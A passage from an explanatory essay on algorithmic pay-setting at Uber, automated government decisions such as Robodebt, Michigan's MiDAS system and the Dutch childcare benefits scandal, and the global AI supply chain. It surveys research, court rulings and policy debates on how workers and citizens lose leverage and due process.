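Dubal contrasts this with the scientific management of Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers' movements in the early twentieth century. Taylor's methods were harsh, but he argued that they would give workers and managers the same known rules. A factory owner who paid by the hour also had a reason to avoid idle time, whereas a platform that pays only for trips can keep many drivers waiting at little cost to itself.

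Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination is broad, and some of the practices it covers are much better documented than others. Hourly pay can differ even when a company applies the same formula to everyone and predicts nothing about individual workers. In a 2021 study of more than a million Uber drivers, Cody Cook and colleagues found that men earned more per hour than women, and attributed the gap to where drivers worked, their experience and how fast they drove. Dubal replies that Uber designs the formula that rewards these differences.

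Direct evidence that Uber estimates the lowest pay each driver will accept is harder to find. WFDD (2023), a radio station, reported that two brothers opened the app in the same room and received slightly different offers for nearly identical trips, but one test cannot show why. Uber said in 2021 that claims of pricing based on user profiles were "completely unfounded and factually incorrect." In early 2024, however, its chief executive told investors that the company was matching trips to drivers based partly on the drivers' preferences and behaviour, to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver."

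When Dubal wrote in 2023, American law generally allowed such practices if companies obeyed minimum wage and discrimination laws. Classifying drivers as employees would give them a wage floor and the right to form a union. But it would not by itself stop a company from personalising their pay, according to Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*.

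### Uber pay before and after dynamic pricing

Binns and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, used Uber's own records to test some of the drivers' complaints. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. 258 British drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had done the same in the rest of Britain. Dynamic pricing sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

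Hourly pay depends heavily on which time counts as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber pays them only from the time they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
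| Average hourly pay, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour on a trip, after driver pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The revenue figures compare the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024, so part of that increase may reflect inflation. They leave out Uber's other costs.

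After Uber changed its pricing formula, drivers' pay fell by 14% if waiting time counts as work, but by only 3% if it doesn't. These figures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53% after it, so longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the 14% fall. Waiting time depends on how many drivers Uber admits and how many passengers want a ride, so the new formula may have mattered less than the 14% figure suggests.

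Uber's average share of each fare stayed the same while its revenue rose because it took a larger percentage of expensive fares. For example, if it takes 25% of a £10 fare and 25% of a £40 fare, it keeps £12.50 in total. If it takes 10% of the first fare and 40% of the second, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17. In the actual data, Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips by paying the driver more than the passenger had paid.

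Of the 114 drivers with records throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. They worked similar hours and had similar experience, but those whose hourly earnings rose tended to accept more of the trips they were offered.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether past experience still helped predict a driver's pay. They trained a statistical model on more than 60 details of one year's trips, such as distance, duration and time of day, then used it to predict pay the next year. They scored the predictions with R-squared, where 1 is perfect and a negative number is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. One trained on 2022 trips scored –54 on 2023 trips, but one trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips.

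The new pay system made drivers' old knowledge of little use, but a model could predict pay again once it had data from enough trips under the new rules. This is evidence against the idea that pay now depends mostly on who the driver is, although the model could miss small differences in pay between individual drivers. The model also had records pooled from many drivers, which no single driver has.

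The sample is a small part of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers who already had problems with Uber may have been more likely to join. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, nonetheless present lower earnings as a result of the new pricing.

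For *FairFare*, Calacci and colleagues (2025) gathered records of 76,625 trips from 45 drivers in the United States and found that companies kept about 30% of what passengers paid. The records run from 2017 to 2024 and cover several pricing systems, so they are weak evidence of the effect of any one change.

### Four ways AI can weaken workers

Data & Society's *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, March 2026) extends the argument from ride-hailing to workplaces in general. It describes four "trajectories" by which employers and technology companies gain power over workers, based on existing research, press reports and 15 interviews with 21 experts in fields such as health care, warehousing and journalism. The report offers a framework for further research and does not measure how common each trajectory is.

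For *(404) Job Not Found* (2026), the anthropologist Anuli Akanegbu spent months in Atlanta observing training courses and technology events and interviewing workers, most of them Black. Mateescu and colleagues use her study as evidence only for their fourth trajectory, but her findings can also illustrate the other three.

*Weaponized efficiency* means demanding more from workers by using productivity measures they cannot influence. Amazon, for example, simulates its warehouses with artificial data and uses the simulations to set targets for real workers. In Atlanta, a project manager at a global technology company told Akanegbu that its AI certificate helped the firm justify high rates to clients. When asked, she said her own pay would "absolutely not" rise too.

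Under *institutional capture*, schools, hospitals and public agencies that are short of money come to depend on AI companies, which gain influence over how these institutions work. For instance, faculty members say California State University's partnerships with Amazon, OpenAI and others bypassed the usual process for choosing technology. Akanegbu found a milder form of this influence in job training. Microsoft helps define what it means to be good at AI by offering a test of digital and AI skills whose top levels depend mainly on using Microsoft's own AI tools and guiding others in their use.

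*Occupational erosion* occurs when companies redefine a skill to pay less for it, often while using workers' output to train AI. The Washington Post said it would hire more nonprofessional writers and have an AI editor coach them. A few months later, it laid off many professional staff, though this sequence does not prove that the plan caused the layoffs. Laila, a recent graduate in Atlanta, described an earlier stage of this process. She said employers assumed that young people already knew how to use AI, so they gave them too little time to learn the job.

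The fourth trajectory, *racial and structural inequality*, concerns how the benefits and harms of AI are distributed. Akanegbu found that office workers could often take AI courses through their employers. Working-class adults, most of them Black, attended free courses without being paid for their time, and some of these courses ran all day from Monday to Friday. One non-profit could sometimes pay trainees $200 a month, which was not enough to replace a job. The courses prepared people for entry-level work even if they had years of experience, and none that she observed promised a job at the end. The only programme she found that paid people a wage to learn was DataWorks at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which hires trainees for a year with health insurance.

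Akanegbu's interviews are good evidence of what these workers experienced, but they cannot show how widespread the problems are or whether trainees did better than similar people who took no course. Mateescu and colleagues' further claim that the four trajectories reinforce one another in a cycle is still a hypothesis. Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype* announced a larger study across several industries for 2026.

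### Efficiency, flexibility and consistency

Defenders of algorithmic management reply that it can make work more efficient and flexible, and treat workers more consistently than human managers do. The evidence for flexibility is substantial. Using Uber's data, Keith Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that drivers' gain from the work, measured as their earnings above the minimum they would have accepted for each hour, was more than twice what it would have been under less flexible arrangements. Cook and colleagues found that women who fitted driving around family responsibilities did not earn much less as a result.

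Companies may be able to offer this flexibility without treating drivers as independent contractors. Dubal cites an unpublished 2021 study of a delivery company, Bring Your Package, that hired its contractors as employees when California tightened its rules. The company did not become less efficient, and its workers kept the flexibility they wanted.

Software can also reduce wasted time. In 2016 Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found that, in most of the American cities they compared, Uber drivers carried passengers for more of their working time than taxi drivers did. But those figures predate dynamic pricing. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the British study spent more time waiting for their next trip than carrying passengers. Passengers still benefit because a car is more likely to be nearby, but drivers bear much of the cost.

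Higher pay in busy areas is also useful because it draws drivers to where people need them. But a company can vary pay with demand without hiding the formula or offering two drivers different rates for the same trip.

Whether software makes pay more consistent depends on the rule it applies. Uber's old system was also automated, and it took the same percentage from every fare, so drivers could check their pay and earned more when passengers paid more. Uber gave up this consistency when it adopted dynamic pricing, which was a business decision rather than a result of automation itself.

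### Losing leverage before losing work

Workers can lose power in this way without advanced AI or job losses. Amazon's scorecards and Uber's bonuses were in use before ChatGPT, and Uber still needs people to drive. In the argument for gradual disempowerment, institutions stay responsive to people partly because they need human work. But Uber's need for drivers gives each driver little leverage, because another is usually waiting nearby. Workers benefit from a company's dependence on them mainly when they can withhold their labour together.

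Algorithmic management can make it harder for workers to act together. Adil, a Syrian refugee who drove for Uber, told Dubal that he kept driving while falling behind on his bills because his friends seemed to earn more and he thought he might work out how. When everyone's pay differs for unknown reasons, workers may blame themselves or each other before they blame the company. If some drivers log off in protest, surge pricing can also raise pay for those who keep working.

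Mateescu and colleagues write that largely automated personnel systems at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, kept workers at a distance from managers and made it harder to raise grievances. The company used these systems in its campaign against the warehouse's first union election.

Even so, drivers have organised. British drivers won the Supreme Court case that established their status as workers, and later pooled their data for the Oxford study. Drivers' records from *FairFare* supported a campaign in Colorado for a law that requires platforms to disclose more about fares. Dubal studied people who were already organising, so her research cannot show how many others did not join them because their pay was unpredictable.

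Workers who cannot bargain over a pay formula today would be in a weak position to bargain over being replaced later. Uber also learns from drivers' trip records where and when passengers want to travel, and that information would be just as useful to a company with driverless cars.

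## How automated government decisions weaken the right to be heard

Uber drivers have few legal means of finding out how the company set their pay, but people usually have stronger rights against a government. Before an agency stops a benefit or demands money, it generally owes them notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest the decision. American lawyers call these protections due process. In the automated administrative state, agencies use software to make or largely determine decisions about individuals. Critics argue that such an agency can formally keep these protections while making them nearly useless.

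In *The Automated Administrative State*, American law professors Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo (2019) describe how US agencies first used computers to help officials make decisions and later let the computers make them. Software has ended cancer patients' public health insurance, refused people food aid and started debt collection against parents. The best-documented case comes from Australia.

### From statute to debt notice

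Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits between 2015 and 2019. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, later obtained more than 958,000 government documents about the scheme. The commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lets readers follow a decision from the law to the demand for payment.

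Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight, so that people who lose work get help when they need it. Officials had long compared the earnings people reported with the annual wages employers reported to the tax office. Each year they picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies for review. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payment records before raising a debt.

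Robodebt removed most of this work. Software found the discrepancies and told people to explain them online. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the wages evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. The software divides her annual wages of A$26,000 (13 × A$2,000) by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

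supposed overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

supposed debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings for the months she worked, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefits then.

The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients do. Peter Whiteford analysed official records for the royal commission and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He found that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had stable incomes over a year. The example above is almost the same as the case of Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time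 for six months before she became a student and claimed a study allowance. She brought one of the court cases that ended the scheme.

Many people had no real chance to correct the result. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letter so that recipients would reply online. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact. People who confirmed their annual wages got no warning that the software would average those wages. By late January 2017, 76% of those in the online scheme had received a debt calculated this way, and the notices did not explain how.

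Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Its members ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each of those cases but kept averaging other recipients' wages. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so those recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

### How the rule changed without a vote

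In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the Social Security Act. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved it, so the software applied a rule that parliament had never passed. A bill to permit averaging would have had to cut people's entitlements retrospectively, and the royal commission was certain that it would have met opposition in parliament.

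Officials also concealed the problem from the people who were supposed to check their work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It found that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it followed the law. The anti-corruption commission cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison, and said it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

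The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In that judgment, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a first settlement of A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. In the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million and condemned the people who devised the scheme for disregarding individual rights.

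Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

Rules can also change without anyone intending it. The main example in Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided who qualified for food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Between 2004 and 2007, its programmers built in more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits found in neither federal nor state law, and officials took about two years to correct it. Staff sometimes entered invented data to make the system produce the right answer.

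American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Nobody could comment on Colorado's rules because they existed only in code. Citron adds that agencies may come to prefer rules that are easy for computers to apply. In Massachusetts, for instance, technology staff talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been expensive to automate.

### Technological due process

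Citron argues that due process developed for two separate activities. When an agency decides one person's case, that person has a right to notice and a hearing, but when it makes a rule for many people, the public can comment instead. Software decides cases and makes rules at the same time, so a person who loses a benefit may not know which protection they need.

She imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food aid, but Colorado's automated system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded everyone who stays with relatives. The system also asked caseworkers whether an applicant was a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state policy,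 and the answer may have affected the result. Because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, neither the woman nor her caseworker could find out why it classified her that way.

A hearing might not help her much without an expert to examine the code. American courts decide how much procedure a person deserves with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The test weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

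In money terms, a safeguard is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of error × size of the loss > cost of the safeguard

Suppose the woman stands to lose $3,000 of food aid, and an expert who charges $50,000 would reduce the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit to her is only $300, so a court would probably refuse. But if the same faulty rule affects 10,000 people, a single examination of the code would be worth $3 million to them. The expected benefit would exceed the expert's fee if the rule affected at least 167 people. Citron objects that the test compares the high fixed cost of understanding a program with the benefit to one claimant, although everyone else subject to the same code would benefit too. A court could avoid part of this problem, since *Mathews* requires judges to consider the general run of cases, but someone must first discover that the cases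 share a fault.

Citron's proposed technological due process would shift some safeguards from individual hearings to checks on the whole system. Agencies would record how the software reached each decision, test the software against cases with known answers and open its rules to public scrutiny, though trade secrecy can obstruct that scrutiny when a contractor owns the code. Hearing officers would have to explain why they relied on a computer's conclusion. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend the argument to scores that predict how people will behave, which can be harder to contest because the predicted behavior has not yet happened.

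### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013, while under financial pressure. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that unemployment in the state reached 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage reports. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the program treated it as fraud if someone had earned wages at any time in a three-month period but reported none for one week of it. A federal trial court in the Eastern District of Michigan called the formula "income-spreading". The formula has the same flaw as Robodebt, since a person can work in January and be unemployed in March.

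The program then sent multiple-choice questionnaires to people's online accounts without explaining why they were under suspicion. Failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain answers led to a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency then took money from people's wages and tax refunds. In a ruling quoted by the AI Incident Database, the trial judge, David Lawson, wrote that the system that the program replaced had sent adequate notices. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported the state auditor's finding that people had missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly.

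Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings in a first group of cases were wrong. A fuller review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that 85% of the findings were reversed, but Robert Charette's account in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018) gives that figure only for the 40,195 cases that the software decided alone. In the other 22,589, which involved a person, 44% of the findings were wrong. Human involvement may have prevented many mistakes, but the agency did not assign cases to people at random, so the two groups may have differed.

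Michigan later admitted that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. A judge gave the $20 million settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people made most of the decisive choices. The tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. If a parent could not prove a small part of the cost, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. They also investigated some childcare agencies as suspected fraud rings and stopped payments to all the parents who used them.

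From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them why an application had scored high. A parent could therefore spend months responding to a suspicion that neither they nor the official could explain.

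A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, because legislators had written a harsh law and the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

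| System | What software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Matched records, averaged wages, calculated debts | Chose the averaging rule, hid legal advice, answered enquiries, processed some cases by hand |
| MiDAS | Flagged claims, sent questionnaires, found fraud, started collection | Took some part in about a third of fraud findings |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications for risk | Investigated families, stopped payments, demanded full repayment |

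The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence that automation alone deprives people of a hearing. Parents would have faced ruinous demands under the same law even if officials had selected them by hand. Robodebt also began with a partly manual version that used the same averaging. Automation greatly increased the number of people affected. Australian officials had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but by late 2016 the software was sending 20,000 letters a week.

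The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that governments try automated decision systems first on poor people, who have the fewest means to resist. In Indiana, a contract with IBM replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms. The state denied more than a million applications for benefits in three years, 54% more than in an earlier three-year period. Many applicants had missed a call or left out a document and received a notice that they had failed to cooperate. The notice did not say which document was missing.

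### Whether human oversight works

Many governments promise that an official will review what the software recommends. Caseworkers already did this in the Colorado, California and Texas systems that Citron studied, and the systems still produced vast numbers of wrong decisions. She attributes part of the failure to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Officials may also forget how to apply the rules if software normally does it for them.

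In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. They did worse than an algorithm even when they could see its prediction, and they could not tell when it was likely to be wrong. Its predictions also influenced them differently depending on the defendant's race. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so judges might behave differently.

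Green also thinks oversight policies can do harm, because an agency may use them to justify a faulty system and then blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm is suitable and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a more hopeful result. The county uses software to score reports of possible child neglect, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had their own information from the call and the family's records, and they had the authority to disagree. Dutch officials, who received a risk score without reasons, had less to compare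 it with. The information and authority officials have therefore seem to matter as much as whether a human is present.

### The case for automated decisions

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies can use machine learning without violating constitutional or administrative law. On due process, they rely on the same *Mathews* test that Citron criticises. The test favours accuracy, so an algorithm could satisfy it better than a human official if it makes fewer mistakes. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese adds that responsible automation can advance democratic principles. He worries that people will miss the empathy of a human official, though he recognises that existing bureaucracies do not always offer it.

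Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human judgment can be biased and hard to explain too, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may protect people better. A system is well-calibrated, roughly, if its predictions match what happens. If it gives a group of claimants a 20% risk of fraud, about one in five should turn out to have committed fraud.

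Robodebt and MiDAS do not refute these arguments, because neither depended on a carefully tested predictive model. A simple trial on past cases would have exposed the faults in both. But an agency can measure accuracy only if it learns about its mistakes, often through appeals. When people do not understand a notice or never receive it, they do not appeal, and a wrong decision looks the same in the agency's records as a correct one. Accuracy therefore cannot fully replace the right to be heard, because agencies need to hear from people to measure it.

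Calo and Citron (2021) raise a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State*, a longer article with the same title as their earlier essay. American legislators gave agencies wide powers because officials were supposed to have expert knowledge and could adapt to new circumstances. They argue that an agency gives up these qualities when it hands its judgment to software it does not understand. Calo and Citron would still let agencies adopt a tool, but only when it strengthens these qualities, for example by helping staff notice patterns in complaints.

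This argument would be much weaker if software became more expert than the officials. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, judge legitimacy by consent, reasons that citizens could accept and democratic authorisation, and think it is a mistake to equate legitimacy with expertise or efficiency. Robodebt would have been illegitimate by the standard of democratic authorisation even if its calculations had been correct, because Cabinet approved it on false information and parliament never voted for its central rule.

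### Rules and practice in 2025 and 2026

US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 and classed 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's rules for such systems with memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test these systems, assess their effects, train the staff who use them and provide human oversight. They must also let people affected by a decision appeal to a human where appropriate.

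The new memorandum dropped earlier requirements to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision had harmed and, where practicable, to let them opt out. People who do not know that AI was involved will find it harder to challenge its reasoning. Senior officials can waive the safeguards, and the memorandum does not itself give anyone a right to sue. It also does not govern state agencies such as Michigan's, which run unemployment insurance and much of the welfare system.

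Simple record matching can fall outside AI rules. In spring 2025, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a federal crime database and found about 6,400 matches. They then cancelled thousands of students' legal-status records, often without telling the students. The Associated Press reported on one student in Texas whose only match was a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. His name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students, and within a day of receiving it an official ordered all of their records terminated. A human made the decision, but in a way unlikely to reassure Green. After dozens of lawsuits, the government restored the records.

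British data protection law used to forbid most fully automated decisions that significantly affected a person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many more, though it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The change moves British law closer to Huq's position, but these safeguards depend on people noticing a mistake and having the time to pursue it.

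Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules, plain explanations and a clear path to review, and a body with the power to audit the systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government agreed to consider both. From 10 December 2026, changes to the Privacy Act will require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate. These disclosures will not tell people how a program reached a decision about them.

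Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to expose Robodebt, thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the underlying causes, and he calls for broader measures in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The problem of unlawful calculations has also outlasted Robodebt. In July 2025 a court ruling on an older way of dividing wages between fortnights meant the government would have to recalculate more than A$4 billion of welfare debts, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). The government responded with a bill to make the old method lawful retrospectively, so this time parliament could debate the rule.

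### Citizens lost influence, but officials did not

Robodebt fits one part of Kulveit and colleagues' account of states that become less responsive as they need people less. The scheme was meant to save money by cutting most of the work done by compliance officers, who had been able to notice when a claim made no sense. Recipients had little leverage because the government could deduct the supposed debt from their benefits or tax refunds without their cooperation.

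But power stayed with people in government. Ministers and senior officials chose the averaging rule, kept using it after warnings and ended it when government lawyers told them they would lose in court. Dutch officials decided how harshly to treat parents, and Michigan's agency switched off automatic fraud findings in 2015. Whether officials could lose control to more capable systems is a separate question.

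The scheme also needed more human labour than its designers had planned. The online system worked so badly that the Australian government had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. A modern AI system might answer most of those enquiries, so fewer people in government would hear the complaints.

Citizens could still resist from outside. Journalists published their stories, two women took the government to court, and voters made the royal commission possible by changing the government in 2022. These are forms of what Kulveit and colleagues call explicit alignment. They worked in Australia, but only after four years of unlawful debts, and they depended on courts and elections that could still force ministers to respond.

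## How the AI supply chain shifts costs and control between countries

Robodebt's victims could sue the Australian government and vote against it. But a Kenyan who labels text for an American AI company cannot vote in the United States, and the company may argue that Kenyan courts have no authority over it. Several scholars say this arrangement repeats old colonial relationships, and some call it a new stage of colonialism.

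### From the mine to the model

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, describes AI as an extractive industry that takes minerals, energy, cheap labour and data from people and places that get little in return. She visits a lithium mine in Nevada, and describes tin mining on two Indonesian islands and a lake of toxic mud in northern China where rare-earth refiners dump their waste. Later chapters apply the same idea to data. Facial recognition researchers, for example, used American police photographs without the consent of the people in them.

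Crawford's mining examples show serious harm, but not how much of it AI causes. In 2016 Amnesty International reported that children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo earned one or two dollars for up to twelve hours' work in cobalt mining. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars, phones and laptops, so those children would probably have faced the same conditions without AI.

According to *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (de Souza, Smith and Taylor, 2024), technology companies are building large data centres in poorer countries, where water and electricity cost less and environmental rules are looser. For *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao interviewed people in Chile and Uruguay who opposed such projects. One comparison in the book overstated a planned Chilean centre's water use roughly a thousandfold because of a unit error, which Hao acknowledged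 after the writer Andy Masley questioned the figure. The residents' complaint that nobody had properly consulted them does not depend on that figure.

In simplified form, the chain distributes money, harm and control as follows.

| Step | Who earns money | Who bears the harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Mining and refining companies, governments, miners | Miners and people who live near mines and waste | Mining companies and governments that control exports |
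| Energy and data centres | Electricity suppliers, builders, cloud companies | Residents who share the water and power supply | Cloud companies and officials who issue permits |
| Data collection | Platforms, data brokers, some publishers | People whose data others use against them, artists who lose work | Platforms and AI developers |
| Labelling and moderation | Outsourcing companies, and workers at low wages | Workers who must look at disturbing material | Clients, through instructions and software |
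| Finished model | Developers and cloud companies | People whose language or circumstances the model handles badly | Developers |

### What is literally colonial about data

In *Data colonialism* (2018), Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego introduced the thesis that the mass taking of data from human life continues the colonial taking of land and labour.

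*Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) argues that the term "data colonialism" is not a metaphor, because the practice serves the same function that colonialism served over centuries. Powerful outsiders dispossessed people of a resource and made this seem normal, which gave capitalism new fuel. Spain and Portugal seized land, minerals and labour, and on this view companies today seize human life itself in the form of data.

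Couldry and Mejias follow historians such as Sven Beckert, who holds that slavery and plantations were central to the growth of industrial capitalism and not merely a stage before it. They reason that if colonial resources made industrial capitalism possible, mass data collection might prepare the way for another kind of economy. Social media companies collect this data, but so do employers, delivery firms, data brokers and makers of household devices. Couldry and Mejias expect "data relations", their term for the arrangements that let companies gather data from daily life, to become as ordinary as paid employment.

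Colonisers often justified taking inhabited land by treating it as though it belonged to nobody. Julie Cohen finds a similar idea in the legal treatment of personal data as free for the taking. Couldry and Mejias add that enthusiasts for "big data" claim a superior way of knowing the world, much as Europeans claimed superior reason.

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, acknowledge three differences from historical colonialism: physical violence plays a smaller part, power has two centres (China and the West), and data collection disrupts people's lives less visibly, though Couldry and Mejias expect its long-term effects to be profound. They think Zuboff's hope of restraining a few rogue companies is inadequate, because so much of the economy now depends on collecting data.

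Hao makes a looser comparison, using empire as a metaphor for companies such as OpenAI. She says they resemble empires because they claim resources that belong to others, exploit labour, control the production of knowledge and justify all this with a mission to benefit humanity. She also says that today's AI companies do not use the open violence of the old empires.

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues that technology companies seek control over social and economic life in Africa while presenting their products as aid. Her examples include Facebook's project to map the continent's population and lending apps that judge borrowers by data from their phones. She reports that Nigeria imports about 90% of its software. Imported systems may suit local needs poorly, and they leave African developers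 with fewer customers and less reason to build alternatives.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, wrote partly from inside the industry, since Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at Google's AI company DeepMind. Their central term is coloniality, which means the relations of power that survive after colonial rule ends. They look for it in three processes:

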